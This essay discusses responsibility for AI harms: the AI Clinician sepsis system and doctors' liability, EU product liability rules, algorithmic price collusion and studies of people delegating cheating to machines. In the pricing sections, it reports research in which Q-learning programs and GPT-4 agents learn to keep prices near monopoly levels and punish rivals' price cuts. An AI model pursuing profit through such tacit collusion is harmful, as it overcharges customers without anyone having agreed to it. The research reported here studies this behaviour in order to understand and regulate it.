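The most direct way to show this would be to follow the system's advice for some patients, treat others normally and compare the results. Burton and colleagues consider such a trial ethically and practically difficult, because doctors would sometimes have to give doses they thought unwise. Komorowski and colleagues therefore used off-policy evaluation, which uses the records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how well another would have performed.

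Their method gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the AI policy's choices. At each four-hour step, it calculates the ratio ρ = π₁(a | s) / π₀(a | s), where π₁ is the probability that the AI policy would choose the dose combination the patient received and π₀ is the probability that doctors would. It then multiplies the ratios for all the steps. For this calculation, the researchers had the AI policy choose its preferred combination 99% of the time and one of the other 24 the rest of the time.

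Suppose doctors treating patients in some state chose the AI's preferred combination for 20% of them and another combination for another 20%. A patient who received the preferred combination has a ratio of 0.99/0.2, or about 5. If the AI policy divides its remaining 1% equally, a patient who received the other has a ratio of about 0.0004/0.2, or 0.002. A single disagreement therefore almost removes a patient from the calculation, and the average record had more than 14 steps, so the estimate depends mostly on patients whose doctors happened to agree with the software nearly all the time.

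This method gave the AI policy a median value of 84.5 and the doctors' policy 56.9, on a scale from −100 to +100. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. The recommended doses may have been better, but doctors may also give unusual doses to unusually ill patients, who are more likely to die whatever the dose.

When Jeter and colleagues used this kind of evaluation, a policy of giving no drugs at all scored better than the doctors in most of their runs. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the method had evaluated the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, because the sicker ones had all received drugs. They argued that the AI Clinician could not owe its score to the same bias, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. Their argument makes it less likely that the AI policy amounted to doing nothing. But they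 also conceded that the method can give a dangerous policy a high score, so a high score is weak evidence that a policy is safe.

They also defended the system by saying it recommended only treatments doctors already used. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended combination. In the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, 5% or fewer had. A doctor would be right to hesitate over one of these rarer recommendations, although a rare treatment is not necessarily wrong.

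Komorowski and colleagues called the system a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready as a medical device". Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, was more optimistic and mentioned plans for trials in British hospitals and a commercial product.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) later defined four hazards in treating sepsis and checked how often the AI Clinician and human doctors chose doses that would create them. The software made fewer hazardous choices than the doctors in three of the four scenarios, with no significant difference in the fourth. The researchers then added safety constraints to the reward and retrained the system, which made it safer without lowering its estimated performance.

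This is a practical way to narrow the semantic gap because it adds something doctors know to the specification, but it works only for hazards that someone has thought of. The comparison with doctors is also imperfect, because a doctor may have had a good reason for a dose that looks hazardous and not recorded it.

The AI Clinician is now dated, but researchers still use its method of testing. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* describes a February 2026 experiment with a newer algorithm that learned from the same Boston database and chose among 25 dose combinations. Its developers did not test it on live patients either. Among other things, they measured how often the software agreed with the doctors, which can reveal strange advice but can't show that the software improves on the doctors' decisions.

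Hospitals use other AI tools for sepsis, especially to warn staff that a patient may be developing it. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reports that most of the evidence for choosing fluids with AI still comes from past records. It describes decision support as appropriate at this stage but calls for stronger evidence before software treats patients unsupervised.

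### From the semantic gap to blame and compensation

Burton and colleagues argue that the semantic gap leads to two others. One is the responsibility gap that philosophers debated in the case of weapons. Moral responsibility requires control and foresight, and developers who can't fully specify what they want have less control over what the system recommends and are less able to foresee it. The gap is narrower when software gives advice than when it acts autonomously, because a doctor decides whether to follow the advice.

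The third gap, which Burton and colleagues call the liability gap, concerns compensation. If a doctor employed by a hospital negligently gives a patient too much fluid, the patient can sue the doctor, and the hospital is vicariously liable for its employee's negligence. If software replaced the doctor and made the same mistake, the patient could not sue the software, because it is not a legal person. The hospital would not be vicariously liable either, because no employee would have done wrong. The patient bears the loss unless someone can prove a separate fault by the hospital or the manufacturer.

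Software that gives advice can create a smaller version of this gap. If it was reasonable for the doctor to rely on the software, the doctor was not negligent, even if a human colleague would have been negligent for giving the same advice. The patient may then have nobody to sue successfully.

Burton and colleagues propose closing the gap with a form of vicarious liability for software. A hospital would pay for harm done by its AI system as if the system were an employee, though the system would gain no rights. They want the law to be "tech neutral", so that a hospital can't reduce its legal costs by replacing people with software that is no safer. This would help patients, but it would not settle whether a doctor or a developer deserved blame.

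### The doctor as a liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, worry about the opposite outcome, in which the doctor is held liable for the software's mistake. They compare the doctor to a heat sink, which absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. The idea resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but it concerns legal liability.

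In hospitals, the software reads the patient's electronic record and recommends a treatment, and the doctor either accepts the recommendation or makes a different decision. NHS England's guidance requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision and says that this person may be legally accountable for it. Developers have a reason to like this arrangement, because regulatory approval is cheaper and faster for software that supports a decision than for software that makes a diagnosis.

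If the patient is harmed, the doctor is the easiest person to sue. The patient has to show that the doctor's treatment was negligent and caused the harm, which is a familiar kind of claim. The hospital will be vicariously liable, and it can afford to pay. A claim against the developer would require experts to find a defect in software that even its makers may not understand. A doctor who loses could try to recover some of the money from the developer, but would face the same problem of proof, and the developer may have excluded such claims in its contract.

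Lawton and Morgan were also among those who described the liability gap, and the two worries are compatible. A court may hold the doctor liable for not knowing better, or it may decide that relying on the software was reasonable, in which case the patient may get no compensation. Either way, the developer is likely to pay little or nothing, although it had the most influence over the advice.

English courts judge doctors by the Bolam test, under which a doctor was not negligent if a responsible group of colleagues would have done the same. *Damned if they do, damned if they don't*, a law firm's note from January 2026, treats the effect of AI on this standard as a central issue. The test works best where professionals have established habits, and few have yet formed around new software. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, has asked for a change in the law. Mondaq reports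 that the organisation fears doctors could face negligence claims both for rejecting good AI advice and for following bad AI advice.

A serious error can harm a doctor emotionally as well as financially. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in one often feel responsible even when the organisation was at fault, and can suffer depression or post-traumatic stress. Learning from the mistake helps many of them recover, but a doctor who can't find out why the software gave its advice may learn nothing except to stop using it.

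### Can the doctor meet the two conditions?

Moral responsibility has two conditions, control and knowledge. The doctor can reject any recommendation, so control seems easier to meet than knowledge, but advice affects people even when they are free to ignore it.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) measured how the AI Clinician influenced 86 intensive-care doctors as they prescribed fluids and vasopressors for patient cases shown on a screen. For some patients, the doctors saw only the case. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's recommendation, or the recommendation with a simple explanation. The AI's recommendation significantly changed their prescriptions. Adding an explanation did not increase the effect, and the doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether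 the explanations influenced them.

So doctors may not know how much the software has affected their decision. This reduces their control somewhat, but the software doesn't force them to follow its advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians used a version of the AI Clinician on real patient cases. Some ignored its advice and some trusted it, but the clinicians often still made their own decisions by following one part of a recommendation and rejecting or delaying another.

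The knowledge condition is harder to apply, and whether the doctor meets it depends on the kind of mistake the software makes. If the software recommends more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with it, the doctor has better information than the software and should reject the advice. A doctor who gives the fluid anyway meets both conditions and probably deserves blame.

A mistake that comes from the training data is different, because the doctor may not know about it and can't discover it by examining the patient. Lawton and colleagues, for example, describe a diabetes system that is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. In sepsis, the result wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because patients often die after good treatment and survive after bad treatment. The doctor controls whether to follow the recommendation but does not know the fact that makes it dangerous.

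Doctors already rely on many things they can't check, such as blood tests. They don't need to understand the chemistry, because the laboratory has measured how often the test is wrong and someone monitors its quality. A doctor with similar figures for an AI system, covering patients like their own, could decide sensibly how much to trust it. No such figures existed for the AI Clinician, because nobody had followed its advice and measured the results.

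The doctor is usually responsible for the decision to rely on the software, but not for a hidden error in its advice. If there was no good evidence that the software worked, relying on it may have been careless. But doctors rarely choose which software the hospital buys. The people who bought it had more time and power to demand evidence, so they should be responsible if there was none. The doctor's position is worst when the hospital expects staff to use the software, gives them no figures on its errors and leaves the final decision to them.

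Lawton and colleagues suggest that the software could predict what would happen under each option, such as the risk of a heart attack with and without insulin, instead of recommending a treatment. The doctor and the patient would discuss the predictions and decide together. A more advanced system could also join the conversation. This approach brings the patient's wishes, which the AI Clinician's reward left out, back into the decision. But the doctor still can't check the predictions, so the knowledge problem remains but now concerns a predicted risk instead of a recommended dose.

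### How jurors judge a doctor who used AI

Two experiments tested whether ordinary people would blame doctors both for following and for rejecting AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a story in which an AI system advised a doctor about a treatment. The system recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. The participants then judged the doctor as jurors might.

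When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care did not get the same protection. These results partly support Medical Protection's position, since refusing the software's advice is not a safe option. But they also suggest that jurors may be fairly tolerant of doctors who follow unusual advice, which is encouraging for systems like the AI Clinician that try to improve on standard care.

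In a randomised study of radiologists' perceived liability, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 American adults a story about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer and was sued. In some versions an AI system had flagged the abnormality, in others the AI had also missed it, and in others there was no AI. The table gives the approximate share of participants who sided with the patient.

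| Version of the story | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |

The radiologist looked considerably worse when an AI system had found the abnormality. When the system had missed it, this helped the radiologist little, and the small differences from the version without AI could be due to chance. The software was therefore mostly an extra risk for a radiologist worried about being sued. That could lead radiologists to order a follow-up for everything it flags, including many false alarms.

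Other participants were also told how often the AI was wrong. This made them more favourable to the radiologist, though the effect was clearer for the brain bleed than for the cancer. Error rates may therefore help doctors in court as well as in treating patients, because the rates let jurors see that ignoring an alarm can be reasonable.

Like the experiments on car crashes, both studies used short written stories instead of full trials. They are also weak evidence of what would happen to a British doctor, because they are about American juries, and in England a judge normally decides a medical negligence claim without a jury.

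### The EU's new rules on defective software

A patient who could sue the developer more easily would have less reason to sue the doctor. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is meant to make suing the developer easier. It replaces a 1985 law on defective products, under which a manufacturer can be liable without having been careless. The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains, so older clinical software remains under the old rules.

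A patient harmed by software faces several problems under the old law. Britain still has its own version, the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

| Question | British Act of 1987 | EU directive of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Probably only if supplied with hardware | Yes, including software used over the internet |
| What if the fault appears after delivery? | The manufacturer generally has a defence | The manufacturer can be liable if the fault comes from updates or learning under its control |
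| Who proves the defect and the causal link? | The patient | The patient, but a court must sometimes presume them |
| What if nobody could have discovered the defect? | The manufacturer has a defence | The defence remains, though countries may restrict it |

The directive treats software developers as manufacturers, and its recitals explicitly include AI systems, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes. A company that sells someone else's software under its own name also counts as a manufacturer, as does a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. A hospital that retrained a commercial sepsis tool on its own patients' data might therefore become a manufacturer. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such code into a product it sells is liable for the product. This would matter for anyone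 who commercialised the AI Clinician, because its code is public.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One bad recommendation would not necessarily make the software defective, since people are not entitled to expect perfect advice about sepsis. A court could consider what the software was for, how its developer presented it and how its ability to keep learning affects safety.

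The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But a patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a defect is proven and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

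A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. The patient does not have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

This would have helped with the opacity that Lawton and colleagues describe, but it would still be hard to prove what caused a death from sepsis. About 19% of the Boston patients died within 90 days. Suppose that a defect raised the risk to 25% for a group of patients. Of every 25 who died, 19 would have died anyway, so the chance that the defect caused any particular death would be only 24%. A family could show that the software was dangerous but not that it probably caused their relative's death.

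### What the directive leaves to national law

The directive applies to manufacturers and some other businesses in the supply chain, such as importers. A doctor who uses defective software is not liable under it, but the patient can still sue the doctor for negligence under national law. The directive benefits the doctor mainly indirectly, because a patient with good evidence of a defect can recover the full amount from the manufacturer even if the doctor's mistake contributed to the harm. The manufacturer may then try to recover some of that money from the doctor or the hospital, if national law allows.

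If the software was not defective, product liability doesn't help the patient. A hospital might use a good tool for the wrong patients or fail to train its staff, and a doctor might ignore an obvious warning. Each country handles these questions of fault in its own way.

The European Commission had proposed a second law for such claims in 2022, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that someone's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

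The withdrawal matters less for software that only gives advice, because the proposal's recitals excluded cases in which a person assessed an AI system's advice and then acted. The Commission reasoned that the harm in such cases could be traced to a human decision, so AI did not make causation harder to prove. That reasoning holds if the only question is whether the doctor's treatment harmed the patient, but it doesn't help a court decide whether the doctor was at fault for trusting the advice.

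## Pricing software told to maximise profit

Pricing software can harm customers while making money for its owner as intended, whereas the AI Clinician could harm patients by giving bad advice. Economists worry that rival firms' programs might learn to keep prices high together without being instructed to or exchanging messages.

Firms were letting software set prices well before language models. In a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, over a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015.

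### Two programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two firms whose products are similar but not identical. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

and earns a profit of (p₁ − 1)q₁. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying neither product. A firm that lowers its price therefore takes customers from its rival and also attracts some who would have bought nothing.

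At the competitive price, neither firm could earn more by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) gives the competitive price as 1.4729 and the monopoly price as 1.9250.

Each firm leaves its price to a separate program that uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program starts without any knowledge of demand or of its rival. It works as follows:

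1. It can choose among 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price.
2. It remembers the prices that both firms charged in the last period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each situation s and each price a, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run profit.
3. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it tries a random price instead, with a probability that starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero.
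4. It observes its profit π and the new situation s′, and replaces Q(s, a) with (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]. Here α controls how fast the program learns, and δ = 0.95 makes later profits count slightly less than immediate ones.
5. The simulation ends when neither program's preferred price in any situation has changed for 100,000 periods.

The AI Clinician calculated the same kind of estimate from old records, while the pricing programs could experiment because a bad price in a simulation hurts nobody.

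Calvano and colleagues measured the share of the possible extra profit that the programs gained, (π̄ − π_N)/(π_M − π_N), where π̄ is the programs' average profit, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and amount of experimentation, and the share was between 70% and 90%. It was 85% in the combination they studied most closely, which they ran 1,000 times. In those runs, when both programs settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78. The profits in the table follow from the demand formula.

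| Situation | Price | Profit per firm in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 0.223 |
| Most common learned price | 1.78 | 0.323 |
| Monopoly | 1.93 | 0.337 |

### How the programs punish a price cut

Each firm has a reason to undercut the other at a price of 1.78, because by the same formula, a firm that cuts its price to 1.58 while its rival stays at 1.78 earns about 10% more in that period. To find out why the programs didn't do this, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for one period and let the other keep setting its own price.

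The other program responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut to 1.58 reduced the long-run profits of the program that made it by about 3%. Economists call such a response punishment, although the program has only learned which prices tend to be profitable after which earlier prices.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since two badly designed programs might overcharge if they never learned that undercutting is profitable. But programs that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't punish a price cut, ended up close to the competitive price. So did programs that gave little weight to future profits. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.35, the share of extra profit fell to 16%.

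The share fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. In early laboratory experiments with people, silent collusion was common between two sellers, rare among three and almost unknown among four or more, although some later experiments found more of it.

### Language models and the wording of the goal

Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which limits its use in a real shop. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced it with GPT-4, which needs no further training. They used two copies of the model, and in each of 300 periods, each received its own firm's costs, recent sales and profits, both firms' recent prices, and the notes it had written in the previous period. The models couldn't communicate, and nobody told them their competitor was a computer.

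Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. In the first, they also told the model not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the second, they suggested trying risky or aggressive options and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level.

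The extra sentence in the second version seems to have changed what the models paid attention to. Their notes contained more about undercutting than they did with the first version, and less about avoiding price wars and keeping prices steady. The sentence didn't tell the models anything new, since models given the first version also answered correctly when asked whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

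Notes like these might not reflect what drives a model's choices, so Fish and colleagues tested them. They went back to an early period in a run, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Its price rose on average by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The replacement also erased some of the model's other notes, which could also have affected the price, but the two kinds of sentence moved the price in opposite directions, which is good evidence that their content mattered.

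Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4, and report that the results held. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, so the question now applies to real markets as well as simulations.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had bought it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes happened around the time the software spread.

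Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. For example, a station might buy it because business is already improving. To reduce this problem, the researchers used decisions by the brands' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt the software.

In an earlier working paper, Assad reports that adopting pricing software raised petrol stations' profit margins by 9%, but only in markets with more than one station. In markets with exactly two, margins did not change if one station adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. This pattern fits collusion better than improved demand prediction, which one would expect to help stations without local competitors too. However, the researchers inferred adoption from prices and couldn't see how the software worked. They knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand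 or software company.

### Would it happen in other markets?

One objection to the simulations is that the programs take too long to learn. If they changed their prices every five minutes, a million periods would last more than nine years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) used newer learning algorithms in the same kind of market and reduced the time to about 50,000 periods, or roughly six months at that pace, but only in some runs. The paper also notes that margins in Germany rose gradually, as one would expect if the software took time to learn.

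Collusion may also depend on training the same two programs together. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the share of extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%. It partly recovered within a tenth of the original learning time. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews work in which collusion broke down when programs faced new opponents, or when they experimented mostly with low prices. But its own results support the idea that collusion can increase when firms use different pricing technology.

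The learning method makes a large difference to how much pricing programs collude. The neural-network programs in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* charged 1.65 on average, only 38% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) trained a very small language model by trial and error in a version of Calvano's market. The model did not learn to collude, while Calvano's learning rule did. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) claims in its title that a whole class of learning programs cannot collude.

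These results make it unlikely that all pricing software colludes, but they don't show that collusion is rare in practice, because firms seldom disclose which algorithms they use. Calvano and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested most complications one at a time, while real markets have many at once. In real markets, prices change for reasons a rival can't see, such as a cheaper supplier, and a program may have difficulty distinguishing deliberate undercutting from a price cut that reflects lower costs.

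### No agreement to prosecute

Suppose two shops use such software and their customers pay too much. The owners never spoke, and their programs only reacted to prices anyone could see. Competition law usually requires an agreement between firms before it holds them liable. The US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade, as an analysis by the California Legislature explains.

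Two managers who learn to match each other's prices without talking usually break no law either. Calvano and colleagues say the law is lenient because regulators consider silent collusion very difficult for people and because a remedy is hard to devise. A court can hardly order firms to ignore each other's prices the way it can order them to stop meeting in secret.

This case therefore differs from that of the surrendering soldiers, in which a human pilot who had done the same thing would have faced trial. The gap in the law existed before pricing software, but the software may make silent collusion common enough for the gap to matter.

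The consequence, higher prices, is clear enough. The harder question is which earlier human decision someone could be liable or blameworthy for.

**Choosing the goal** is the weakest ground for holding a merchant responsible, because almost every business tries to maximise profit and the instruction names a result without a method. A merchant worried about collusion might even ask the model about it first. When Fish and colleagues did so in 2024, ChatGPT replied that it would not help with collusion. They conclude that several merchants could act in good faith and still end up with collusive prices. A merchant who tried both wordings and deliberately kept the one that discouraged price wars would be easier to blame, but would still have made no agreement with a rival.

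Whoever designs the software decides whether it remembers its rival's prices and how much it values future profit. In Calvano's market, removing either the memory or the concern for future profit nearly eliminated collusion. A developer who knows this research can foresee the risk and has some control over it. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) argues that high prices can also arise without memory and may be slow to fall, so removing memory isn't a complete solution. But a developer could at least run the forced price-cut test before selling the product. Whether a developer who doesn't is to blame depends on a standard of care that nobody has settled yet.

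In the German markets with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software, but they rose when both did. Under the NESS test, each adoption is therefore a cause of the increase. Yet each owner can say that the software would have been harmless if the competitor had not adopted it too. Adopting the software is lawful by itself, but it can be evidence of an agreement. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's warning against adopting software on the understanding that others in the industry use it and that it will help stabilise prices. If two owners had such an understanding, ordinary competition law could apply.

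**Keeping the software once prices rose** is the best candidate for blame, because the owner has seen the result and can switch the software off. But the owner may not know why margins rose. A petrol chain could find out by comparing stations whose competitors also use the software with stations whose competitors don't, as Assad and colleagues did. If margins rose only where a competitor also used it, better forecasting would be a poor explanation. The owner of a single shop doesn't have the data to make this comparison.

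Even a chain that discovered the cause and kept the software would probably not be liable under the Sherman Act, because it would not have made an agreement. It could deserve moral blame if firms have a duty to check what their pricing software does. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, suggested in a May 2026 speech that they do. He said that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology, and that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The speech is not a legal rule, but it makes ignorance a weaker excuse for firms that have heard it.

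Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could demand a firm's software and test it in a simulated version of its market, which they could never do with a manager's mind. Such a test could reveal that a program punishes price cuts, but under current law the authorities would still have to show that the firms had an agreement.

### RealPage and the landlords

Prosecutors had more grounds for a case against RealPage, an American company that sells rent-pricing software to landlords. The Department of Justice sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies to the suit in January 2025, including Willow Bridge, one of the largest in the country. According to Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*, the department alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential data, which its software used to recommend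 rents to them and their competitors.

The department argues that this can break the law even if the landlords never communicate directly. Each landlord had decided to share its data with a company that also served its rivals, and RealPage had decided to use the data that way. Prosecutors could name the common vendor as a defendant and describe the data sharing as an agreement. In Calvano's market, the firms had no common vendor, and each program had no information from its rival except the public price.

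North Carolina alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage must stop using confidential data from unaffiliated companies to help landlords set rents, but it did not have to admit wrongdoing. The proposed judgment against Willow Bridge would go further in one respect, by forbidding the company to use nonpublic data from one of its own properties to set rents at another.

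Renters brought their own claims against dozens of landlords. In October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). Several states are still suing, and RealPage argues that its federal settlement has made their claims moot. The states have asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

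These cases ended in settlements, so they did not establish whether sharing data through a vendor amounts to an agreement. The Third and Ninth Circuit appeals courts disagree about related cases, and their disagreement grew in the summer of 2026, when the Third Circuit revived claims against Atlantic City casino-hotels over their use of a common pricing platform.

### What California changed

California amended its own competition law, the Cartwright Act, with a bill called AB 325. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers all industries. The law concerns "common pricing algorithms", which Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* explains are methods that two or more people use and that draw on competitor data to influence a price or another commercial term. It made three main changes:

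- Nobody may use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade.
- Nobody who uses or distributes one may coerce someone else into adopting its recommended price.
- Someone who sues over an alleged conspiracy needs to present facts that make it plausible, and no longer has to present facts tending to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently.

The first change may add little, since conspiracies to restrain trade were already illegal. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* doubts that the law covers any conduct that the Cartwright Act did not already cover. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on ‘Coercive’ Uses* (2025) treats the ban on coercion as a new basis for liability. For example, a vendor that threatened to cut off landlords who rejected its recommended rents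 might break the ban even if the landlords had no agreement among themselves.

The change to lawsuits probably matters most in practice. Companies can arrive at similar prices by colluding or by deciding independently, and before a case begins, the companies usually hold the evidence that would show which happened. A lower threshold gives claimants a better chance of reaching the stage at which they can demand that evidence. To win, they still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

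California's law on common pricing algorithms would not cover the two firms in Calvano's simulation if each had built its own program. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes an explanation that businesses with their own proprietary tools "remain unaffected". It is less clear whether the law would cover the merchants imagined by Fish and colleagues. If they all used the same commercial language model and gave it their competitors' prices, the model might count as a common pricing algorithm. But merchants who acted in good faith would not have conspired with or coerced anyone.

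## Experiments in which people gave a machine a goal instead of instructions

A merchant who tells pricing software to maximise profit may not foresee that it will learn to keep prices high. But a vague goal can also suit someone who wants a dishonest result and would rather not ask for it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this temptation. More than 8,000 people took part, according to an announcement by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*).

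### Four ways to report a die roll

Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning 1 cent for each 1 they reported, 2 cents for each 2, and so on up to 6 cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four conditions. Some people reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reports to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways:

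- They wrote explicit rules, stating which number the machine should report for each possible roll.
- They chose the machine's training data from three sets of example reports. One set was honest, one sometimes exaggerated, and one consisted entirely of sixes.
- They set a goal on a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

For Study 2, the researchers recruited 801 people and let those in the machine conditions choose between delegating and reporting for themselves. About half delegated, and the machine results cover only them. The two studies gave very similar results.

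| Who or what reported | Honest participants | 95% interval, Study 1 | 95% interval, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| A machine with explicit rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| A machine with chosen training data | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| A machine with a goal on a dial | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's dislike of seeing themselves, or being seen by others, as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule to report a 6 after rolling a 1 has to state the lie, which they can avoid by turning a dial towards profit and leaving the details to the machine.

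The machine was a simple program that set a target total between 35 and 60 based on the dial setting, then changed randomly chosen reports until they added up to the target. The results are therefore about how people give instructions, and better AI models don't make them out of date.

### Does vagueness explain the cheating?

The design of the dial may account for part of the effect. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, compared with one of the three training-data options. People choosing a dial position at random would have been honest 14% of the time, close to the 15% observed. But random choice would have put only 14% of people at "maximize profit". The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that over 84% of dial users cheated and that between a third and a half of those cheated as much as possible, which is at least 28% of all dial users. The main results also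 held when the researchers compared the reported totals instead of sorting people into categories.

The results held when the researchers changed the dial's labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit". However, both versions offered profit as a goal, so the change can't rule out that participants thought the researchers considered it a legitimate one.

Cheating fully earned only 25 cents more than reporting honestly. The stakes were the same in every condition, so they can't explain the differences between conditions, but such small stakes make the results harder to generalise. A person who inflates a few die rolls through a machine might still refuse to falsify company accounts that way. Other studies have found that behaviour in the die-roll task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, which is some evidence that people don't treat the task purely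 as a game.

Dishonest people might have been more likely to delegate in Study 2, but that can't be the main explanation, because participants in Study 1 had no choice about delegating. The researchers had also predicted that more people in Study 2 would delegate when they could use the dial or the training data. About half delegated whatever the method, which fits the moral-cost explanation poorly. People took advantage of a vague method when they had one, but they don't seem to have delegated in order to get it.

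Vagueness also can't explain the drop from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, since they had to spell out their cheating. The researchers had not expected this drop. Having something else do the reporting seems to make cheating easier even when the instructions are explicit. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions but found no clear pattern. The idea that a vague goal makes cheating feel less wrong is therefore inferred from what people did. It is still the most plausible explanation for why the dial produced so much more cheating than the rules, though the dial's design probably contributed to the 15% figure.

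### Asking a person or a language model to cheat

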